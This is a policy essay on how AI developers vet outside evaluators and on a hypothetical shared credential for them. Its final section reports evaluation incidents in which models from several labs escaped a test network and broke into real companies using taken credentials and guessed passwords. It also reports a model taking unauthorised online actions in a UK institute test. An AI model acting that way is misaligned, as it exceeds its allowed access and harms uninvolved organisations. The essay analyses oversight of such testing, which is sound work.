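Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of how OpenAI vets individual assessors. It says that OpenAI must review and approve each member of staff before they start, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI approves the organisation first and then the individuals, whereas Anthropic's cyber programme lets an approved organisation choose its own users. The difference makes sense because an embedded assessor will see far more than a user of the cyber programme.

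The company grants this approval, which is not a government security clearance. OpenAI has also set up protocols for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which presumably limit how soon someone can move between an assessor and the company.

Transluce has published an unusually full list of its other terms. Its staff will use devices that OpenAI provides on site. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and to the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model generates while working through a problem. They can request more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs.

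OpenAI receives the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce controls the rest of the text and can tell readers if redactions affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted version, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. OpenAI's review protects the company being evaluated, unlike the ONS's checks on results, which protect the people in its data.

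### How far the access falls short

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. This is better evidence than a critic's complaint, because Transluce agreed to the arrangement and has reason to maintain a good relationship with OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes "scoped rules of access".

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves many of the individual assessors, chooses which employees some of them may speak to, and sets different terms for each organisation. The magazine isn't neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of what it reports. Apollo Research, for example, accepts that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual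 property.

Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the evaluators can say that it declined. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't yet approved.

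Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, calls the four organisations good choices but concludes that the scheme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose work looks to him like a contract to help OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. If the report is right, the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might one day be bought still has some reason to please the potential buyer.

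### The checks compared

The table compares the access programmes with the embedded schemes. Its entries for the embedded schemes come mostly from the terms for METR at Anthropic and for Transluce and Apollo Research at OpenAI, so they may not match other evaluators' terms.

| | OpenAI, cyber | Anthropic, cyber | OpenAI, biology | Embedded at Anthropic | Embedded at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
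| Identity | Government ID for individuals; additional identification for organisations | Details of the person applying | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI reviews each Transluce assessor |
| Employer | Organisation's details and capabilities | Organisation's details | Organisation's details and governance | Anthropic chooses the organisation | OpenAI chooses the organisation |
| Purpose | Defensive work | Security work | Legitimate life science | An agreed assessment | An agreed assessment |
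| Nationality or location | Restrictions on high-risk jurisdictions | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Security | Hardware passkey for individuals | Statement about security controls | Biosafety and security controls, at least for some routes | Company hardware | Screening and on-site devices |
| Conflicts of interest | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No equity or dependence | Screening and disclosure |
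| Who is approved | Individuals or organisations | Organisations; individuals for Defense Access only | Organisations | An organisation's team | The organisation and each person |
| What opens | More capable models for defensive work | Some dual-use requests | Less restricted models, or GPT-Rosalind | Most of what risk staff can see | Selected models, records and staff |
| How long it lasts | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks or four months |
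| Whether another body's approval counts | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |

The access programmes mainly check who the applicant is and what she wants to do. Conflicts of interest matter a great deal for an evaluator but little for a customer, because nobody relies on a bank's security team to judge OpenAI fairly. Another developer could therefore learn something about an evaluator's identity from a cyber programme's approval, but almost nothing about her independence.

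### Google and the government institutes

Much less is clear about how Google vets evaluators. METR lists Google DeepMind among the companies it has worked with to pilot assessments of frontier risks, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. That shows Google has given an outside evaluator access, but it is unclear what Google checked, whether it approved METR's staff individually or how long the access lasted.

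The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies, so a developer that lets them test a model can expect them to have vetted their own staff. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after their release. Each agreement of this kind is between one institution and one company, and gives no standing to outside evaluators who work with the institution.

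METR, one such evaluator, says it partners with the UK institute, belongs to the consortium that the US institute set up, and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. These connections probably improve its reputation with developers. But there is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic treats them as a substitute for its own checks, and it is unclear what the UK and US institutes ask of outside partners before sharing sensitive work.

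### Registers, audits and the EU's code

Public authorities could make some of these decisions instead. In California, AB 1405 concerns a public register of AI auditors. The bill's 2025 text would have made auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and let the public report misconduct. This kind of enrolment identifies auditors, but it doesn't show that they can test a frontier model or keep information about it confidential, and it doesn't oblige developers to hire them.

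The early 2025 text of SB 813, another California bill, would instead have had the state's attorney general vet and designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm.

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires developers to be audited, so someone must be hired to do the audits. An evaluator could still be vetted repeatedly if developers choose their own auditors, because each developer could run its own checks first.

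The EU comes closest to a common definition of a qualified evaluator. The safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to models capable enough to pose systemic risks. Companies that sign it generally undertake to have independent external evaluators test those models. The evaluators must:

- have expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in evaluating models;
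- have suitable information security;
- agree to protect commercially confidential information if they need to see it.

A company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Signing is voluntary, though it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

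These criteria overlap heavily with what Anthropic and OpenAI say they look for. But unlike the Digital Services Act, the code leaves developers to find and judge evaluators themselves, subject to the AI Office's supervision. Two developers could disagree about whether an evaluator meets the three criteria, and the code provides no certificate that she could show them.

### How much vetting do evaluators repeat?

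The evidence on these schemes is thin and consists mostly of announcements, a few press reports and individual cases. None of the accounts includes a survey of evaluators like the one of dbGaP's users, or a log of every contact like the one Shahbaz and colleagues kept in New Zealand.

METR is the best example of an evaluator repeating the process, as it had to reach separate terms with Anthropic and OpenAI even though its published confidentiality policy was the same for both. The companies announced the arrangements within about a month of each other. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access. OpenAI offered a narrower assessment of one training run, under what it called "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements", and acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed. It is unclear how many METR staff are involved in both arrangements, or whether each company asked them for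 the same documents.

The dates give an upper limit on how long vetting took for these first agreements. Anthropic made its announcement about METR 33 days after the September pledges, and OpenAI announced its four assessors 65 days after the pledges. Transluce's staff were due to start about two or three weeks after OpenAI's announcement. But these periods include choosing the evaluators and negotiating what they could see and publish, and the reported disputes were about publication. Checking identities and backgrounds may have taken only a small part of the time. Both companies also knew METR already, so a newcomer might wait longer.

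According to Mother Jones, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face incident. They at first had only two days at OpenAI, but the company later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. More time on site would have helped them, but nothing suggests that OpenAI had to vet them again for each visit, so a credential might not have given them more time.

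The only specific timing for customer approvals is the three hours in AppSec Santa's account. If that were typical, an evaluator could apply to several cyber programmes in a day or two, and repeating the process would hardly matter. Three hours probably isn't typical of embedded work, where a company approves people who will see its unreleased models.

OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum does have a standard, AEF-1, for reporting the conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce will use it in its final report, and has promised to disclose what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. That should help outsiders judge the assessment. To measure the burden of vetting, Transluce would also have to record when it submitted each person's name, what OpenAI asked for and how long it took to answer.

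## A shared credential for AI evaluators

In autumn 2026 METR had to agree separate terms with Anthropic and OpenAI, and there is no sign that either company relied on the other's checks. Several groups have proposed common rules for outsiders who want access to AI models, but these rules mostly cover who should choose the evaluators or how developers should secure the access. A portable credential would have the narrower purpose of letting a developer rely on another body's checks of a person while still deciding who could test its own model.

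### Proposals for common vetting

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes the closest scheme to a shared credential, for models that are already public. Developers would let universities, nonprofits or government bodies choose which researchers may test a model in ways its terms of service forbid. Each organisation would have its own keys to the model and answer for any misuse traced to them. The paper suggests a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that already passes on credits from AI developers.

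Developers that don't want to share that decision could instead run an open appeals process for researchers whose accounts they suspend. Either way, they would promise not to sue people who follow agreed rules for reporting flaws.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, concentrate on security. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to the most advanced models, and describe developers' decisions as ad hoc. They want common security practices, such as screening evaluators' staff and assessing evaluators' security before giving them access, and common names for levels of access. Developers would then ask evaluators similar questions, as NIH's repositories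 now do of researchers, but no developer would have to accept another's decision about an evaluator.

Other proposals would accredit the evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an accreditation programme for auditors, with tiers of certification and rules on conflicts of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that an organisation that assesses AI companies cannot credibly certify its own evaluators, so another party must certify them. It adds that the criteria and institutions for certifying AI evaluators do not exist yet.

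Two more proposals are less like a credential. Aspen Digital calls for public rules on early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, starting with who is eligible, so that defenders can prepare before a wider release. A commentary in Tech Policy Press proposes a network of independent institutes, with their own computers and stable funding, that would test models before and after release.

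### A hypothetical design

The following design is hypothetical and does not appear in any of these proposals. Its parts come from the schemes for restricted data. An evaluator would hold five signed statements, similar to GA4GH's visas. Each would come from a body in a position to know whether it is true and would have its own expiry date.

| Statement | What it would record | Possible source | When it would lapse |
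|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | That a named person has passed an identity check | An identity service | After several years |
| Employer | Her organisation and role | Her organisation | After a few months, or when she leaves |
| Competence | The kinds of test she has shown she can run safely | An examining body | After a year or two |
| Conflicts of interest | Shareholdings, payments, recent jobs and business ties, listed by company | The evaluator, with her organisation's confirmation | After a few months |
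| Secure facilities | Which systems an assessor examined, and for what kind of work | A security assessor | After a year, or after a major change |

A developer or government institute would check the signatures and dates. It would then decide for itself whether she could test a particular model, which safeguards to turn off, whose machines she would use and what she could publish. It could also admit someone without a credential, after vetting her in the usual way.

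The statement on conflicts should list facts without judging whether the evaluator is "independent". Developers may disagree about business ties like Accenture's with Anthropic, and a list would let each apply its own rule. The list also has to name companies, because an evaluator with shares in Google has one kind of conflict when she tests Gemini and another when she tests a competitor's model.

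Competence would be the hardest thing to certify honestly. Relying on a degree or a list of publications would bring back the "good professor" assumption. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests judging evaluators on their observed performance. Where feasible, examiners could add simulated cases to routine work without telling evaluators which ones were tests. The results would be better evidence than a CV, but somebody would have to write the cases and keep them secret in a small field.

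### Who could issue it

Existing identity services and employers could supply the first two statements fairly easily. Every plausible issuer of the statements about competence and security has its own conflict of interest.

- A government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or CAISI, has technical staff and the backing of a state. But it tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.
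- The Frontier Model Forum, through which developers coordinate, would know what companies need from an evaluator. It would also give the companies under test a say in who was qualified to test them.
- The AI Evaluator Forum knows the work. If evaluators controlled the credential, though, they would be certifying themselves and deciding which newcomers could compete with them.
- Universities and nonprofits could vouch for researchers through NAIRR, as Longpre and colleagues suggest. Since NAIRR depends partly on developers' credits, its partners might hesitate to back a harsh critic.
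- A commercial security assessor could inspect facilities, but applicants would pay its fees, and an assessor that failed many of them might lose business.

State backing doesn't guarantee safe testing either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the UK institute reported an incident in its own tests in August 2026. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

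The small size of the field adds to these conflicts. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites research finding that there are few qualified evaluators and that this group overlaps heavily with the companies' staff and contractors. Many evaluators share social circles and ideas about AI risk with people at the companies. Examiners would therefore often know the people they examined.

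Having different bodies issue different statements would limit the damage from any one conflict of interest. For instance, a government institute could commission the security assessments, while a board on which neither developers nor evaluators held a majority could set the competence test. However, each developer would have to decide whether to trust several issuers, which is a smaller version of the problem GA4GH has with trust between pairs of organisations.

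### How much time it could save

The time a shared credential saves depends on how much of the work concerns the person and how much concerns the project. Suppose six institutions each spend *v* hours vetting an evaluator and *e* hours on her project, including agreeing on what she will test and publish. Without a shared credential, they spend 6(*v* + *e*) hours in total. With one, a single issuer spends *v* hours vetting her, and each institution spends one hour checking the credential and *e* hours on the project, for a total of *v* + 6(1 + *e*) hours.

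| Hours on the person (*v*) | Hours on the project (*e*) | Total with separate vetting | Total with a credential | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 300 | 256 | 44 hours (15%) |
| 40 | 10 | 300 | 106 | 194 hours (65%) |

These hours are invented, since nobody has published real ones, but the formula shows why the division of the work matters more than the number of institutions. In the first case, the saving could never exceed 18%, however many institutions joined, because four-fifths of the work is on projects and each institution would still do that part itself. METR announced two embedded arrangements in the autumn. With two institutions, the total would fall from 100 hours to 92. That saving might not cover the cost of the issuer's staff and software, which the calculation leaves out.

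Embedded evaluations are probably closer to the first case, since the reported disputes were about what evaluators could see and publish, which a credential could not have settled. For ordinary cyber access, a credential would save little time if approval really takes only hours.

The case for a credential is stronger when evaluators work in teams. METR sent six people to Anthropic, and Apollo Research assigned six to OpenAI. If vetting takes 10 hours per person and the project takes 40 hours for the whole team, six institutions that each vet a team of six spend 600 hours in total. With credentials, the issuer spends 60 hours vetting the team, the institutions spend 36 hours checking credentials at one hour each, and the projects still take 240 hours. That totals 336 hours, 44% less. This calculation assumes that the same six people work at every institution, which is unlikely for embedded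 work that lasts months but quite possible for tests that a team runs remotely.

A shared credential could reduce the work of checking evaluators without shortening their wait. A faster check won't bring the start date forward if it runs alongside slower contract negotiations, and the same is true of the UK's accreditation when it runs alongside a slower step. The credential would probably most help people who join a team after its contract is in place.

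### What happens when vetting fails

Institutions that share a check also share its mistakes. Suppose an unsuitable applicant applies to all six institutions. Each check wrongly passes such an applicant 5% of the time, and everyone who passes gets access.

| | Six independent checks | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one institution admits her | 26.5% | 5% |
| Chance that all six admit her | 1 in 64 million | 5% |
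| Average number of institutions that admit her | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With six checks, each with a 5% chance of admitting her, the chance that all six stop her is 0.95^6, or 73.5%, so the chance that at least one admits her is 26.5%. The chance that all six admit her is 0.05^6. The average number of admissions is 0.3 whether she has six separate 5% chances of one admission or a single 5% chance of six.

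Which arrangement is safer depends on the harm she could do. If one admission is enough, for example because any of the six models would help her make a weapon, the shared check is safer because it gives her one chance to get through instead of six. Separate checks are safer if access at several companies is much worse than access at one, as it might be with a thief who could compare six developers' unreleased models and security systems. If each admission adds the same amount of harm, the two arrangements are equally risky on average, but failures of the shared check are rarer and larger.

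The calculation assumes that the six checks are independent, so that one institution's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This is doubtful because the institutions read the same CV, call the same referees and probably notice the same published work. Suppose 2% of unsuitable applicants have forgeries good enough to fool every institution, and each institution wrongly admits about 3.1% of the rest. Each institution's overall error rate is still 5%, but the chance that at least one admits an unsuitable applicant falls from 26.5% to 18.7%, and the chance that all six do rises from almost zero to 2%. The more the checks resemble each other, the less protection comes from vetting an evaluator repeatedly.

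A shared issuer could also use some of the saved hours to vet applicants more thoroughly. In the second of the earlier cases, the issuer could double its vetting from 40 hours to 80, and the total would still be 146 hours instead of 300. If the extra work cut wrong approvals from 5% to 3%, the average number of admissions would fall from 0.3 to 0.18. Nobody has measured how often any of these checks fail, so we don't know whether the extra work would have that effect.

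### Liability and trade secrets

If a thief stole an unreleased model from an evaluator's servers after an assessor had certified them as secure, the developer's loss could be far larger than a nonprofit issuer could pay. A developer that had inspected the servers itself would at least know what it had checked, and its lawyers would find that inspection easier to defend than reliance on a certificate.

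A partial solution is to leave liability for the evaluator's conduct in the contract between her organisation and the developer, and to hold the issuer liable only for careless checking. Hurel and colleagues already put most of the relevant protections in contracts, including clauses on intellectual property, the destruction of data, notice of breaches and the date access ends. A credential wouldn't replace any of these. It also wouldn't need to contain anything about the model or the test, so issuing it wouldn't expose trade secrets.

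The developer could also rely on the credential more for some kinds of access than for others. Hurel and colleagues rate six types of access by risk. Sending queries to a model is among the least risky, and altering its internal workings is the most risky. A developer might accept the credential alone for queries and add its own checks for source code or the model's internals. This compromise is sensible, but it weakens the case for the credential. Developers would accept the credential most readily for shallow access, where vetting is probably quick already, and least readily for embedded work, where they approve people one by one.

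### Critics and people without institutions

A developer can accept every statement in a critic's credential and still keep her out by refusing her project. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's employees helped people get into its access programmes, while people without connections might not hear back at all. This impression comes from informal discussions with colleagues, which they acknowledge are an imperfect sample. The commentary in Tech Policy Press makes a similar complaint, that organisations with no relationship to the AI companies often can't get full access to models and training data.

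With a credential, developers could no longer use doubts about an applicant's identity or competence as an excuse to refuse access. If they also had to report how many credentialed applicants they refused, and why, outsiders could look for a pattern. Neither measure would require developers to give critics access. Developers would have to accept something like Longpre and colleagues' proposed commitment not to limit research because it might be against the company's interests, or a law would have to bind them, as the Digital Services Act binds platforms.

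A shared credential could make exclusion worse. If six institutions each wrongly refuse a suitable applicant 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will almost certainly accept her. If all six rely on one issuer with the same error rate, she has a 5% chance of being refused by all six. This is the strongest reason to keep the credential optional and to let applicants appeal to someone other than the issuer.

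Independent researchers have a different problem, because two of the five statements depend on having an organisation. Longpre and colleagues describe an artist who tested the image generator Midjourney and found what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. No employer could have signed a statement of his role, and he presumably had no certified facility, yet his finding was useful. People in poorer countries may face the same obstacle. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a study that found that people and organisations from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society.

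Sponsorship could help some independent researchers. A nonprofit could supervise a researcher and accept responsibility for her, much as a supervisor does for a provisionally accredited researcher in the UK. Longpre and colleagues name EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, as one possible partner. The researcher could use the developer's machines instead of certifying her own, but she would then depend more on the company she was testing. Sponsoring a stranger would be risky, so sponsors would probably choose people they already knew, and the artist might still have found no sponsor.

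### National security and dangerous knowledge

A government can forbid access regardless of what the credential contains, as NIH did when it banned institutions in six countries. It is unclear how export controls and secrecy laws would apply to an evaluator who works with developers in several countries. Hurel and colleagues suggest that access could depend partly on an evaluator's clearance, but one government has no obligation to accept another's. They also want different countries' frameworks to be compatible so that evaluators don't face contradictory demands.

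The credential could include an extra statement of the evaluator's nationality and clearance, which would let developers quickly apply rules that restrict access on those grounds. Developers could also use the statement to turn people away because of their nationality when no rule required it. Evaluators should therefore be able to withhold it unless the developer can name the law that makes it necessary. Even then, the credential would only speed up the application of a government's existing decision.

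A more basic objection is that existing credentials don't certify that someone can be trusted with dangerous knowledge. Neither the UK's training in disclosure control nor the record planned for ICPSR's passport would show whether an evaluator can be trusted with a working method for making a pathogen, or with a flaw that would let an attacker into a hospital's computers. Evaluators would also keep any dangerous knowledge they had gained after their credentials expired.

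Proof of identity and employment could carry over from the older schemes, but competence and security would need new tests. These could cover what an evaluator does when a model produces something more dangerous than expected. Hurel and colleagues recommend protocols for unexpected discoveries, and a duty to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours about capabilities that could be used for good or harm. An examiner could have the evaluator rehearse both. No credential covered so far is a good measure of character, including whether an evaluator would misuse what she learned. The practical safeguard is to let fewer people see the most dangerous results, whatever their credentials.

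### One contractor at four developers

Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models' hacking abilities, had approval from several developers at once, so its case is close to a test of a shared credential. Irregular put models inside a simulated network and told them to break into a fictional company. In 2026, some of the test machines had internet access by mistake, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked real organisations. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was a separate incident.

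Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, affecting three organisations in all. In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude took credentials from the company and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.

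Meta said that its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google's Gemini got into three companies, by guessing passwords in one case and using credentials from a public repository in the other two (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
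|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents |
| May | Google's three incidents |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular |
| Late July | Irregular notifies the developers concerned, by its own account |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has resumed external cyber testing |
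| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents |

A shared approval would probably have changed nothing. All four developers had already accepted Irregular, and no published account suggests that its staff lied about who they were or lacked expertise. A shared credential would presumably have stated their identity, employer and competence truthfully, and the tests would have gone ahead. It is unclear how each developer vetted the company, but if they did so separately, all four checks missed the same fault, so having independent checks gave no extra protection.

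Checking the statement on secure facilities would have been the most likely way to catch the problem, if the assessor had tried to reach the internet from inside a test machine. An annual inspection could still easily have missed it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company typically completes an evaluation in 48 to 72 hours and varies the settings between experiments, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

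A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about the set-up was also partly at fault. It led Anthropic to tell Claude that it had no internet access. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. A credential would not change the work of agreeing the set-up, which the earlier calculation counts as part of *e*, the work on each project. A joint check of the internet connection before each run would have helped more than any statement about Irregular's staff.

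A shared suspension could not have prevented Google's incidents, which happened at least seven weeks before Anthropic found the fault. It also would not have warned the other three developers much sooner, if Irregular did notify them in late July. It might have helped Irregular's other customers more. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company declined to say whether any other clients were affected. If the issuer had notified every institution that relied on the credential, those clients would not have had to depend on Irregular to tell them.

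The public might not have learned more from a suspension notice, which would have identified a faulty test environment but need not have named the models that got out of it. Google confirmed its incidents seven weeks after Anthropic published. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts that delay with Irregular's claim that all four AI companies had the same problem. Google had decided that public disclosure wasn't warranted because the hacked companies had come to no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

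Suspending Irregular everywhere would also have had drawbacks. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks, Reuters reported. A suspension binding all four developers could have stopped much of this testing across the industry, just as the incidents had shown how much it was needed. Lahav says the fix took less than a day. Anthropic accepts that it could have checked the internet connection and monitored the logs itself, so a blanket suspension would have punished Irregular for a failure that was partly Anthropic's.

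The issuer could suspend only the statement on secure facilities and tell everyone who relied on it. Each developer would then decide whether to stop its own tests, and Irregular's staff would keep their other statements. An outside assessor would have to confirm the repair before the issuer restored the suspended statement.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who complained that outsiders could not test anything in Irregular's account. The account gave no total number of incidents, no dates for its corrective measures and no criteria for judging whether they had worked. Woodward also rejected the claim that the disclosures amounted to one incident, since several incidents can have the same cause.

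Instead, each developer has been making its own arrangements. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic planned new rules for third-party testers. Google worked with Irregular on changes to its testing process, and Irregular has promised a white paper on good practice. Unless the developers agree on what counts as a repair, Irregular may have to prove the same repair four times.
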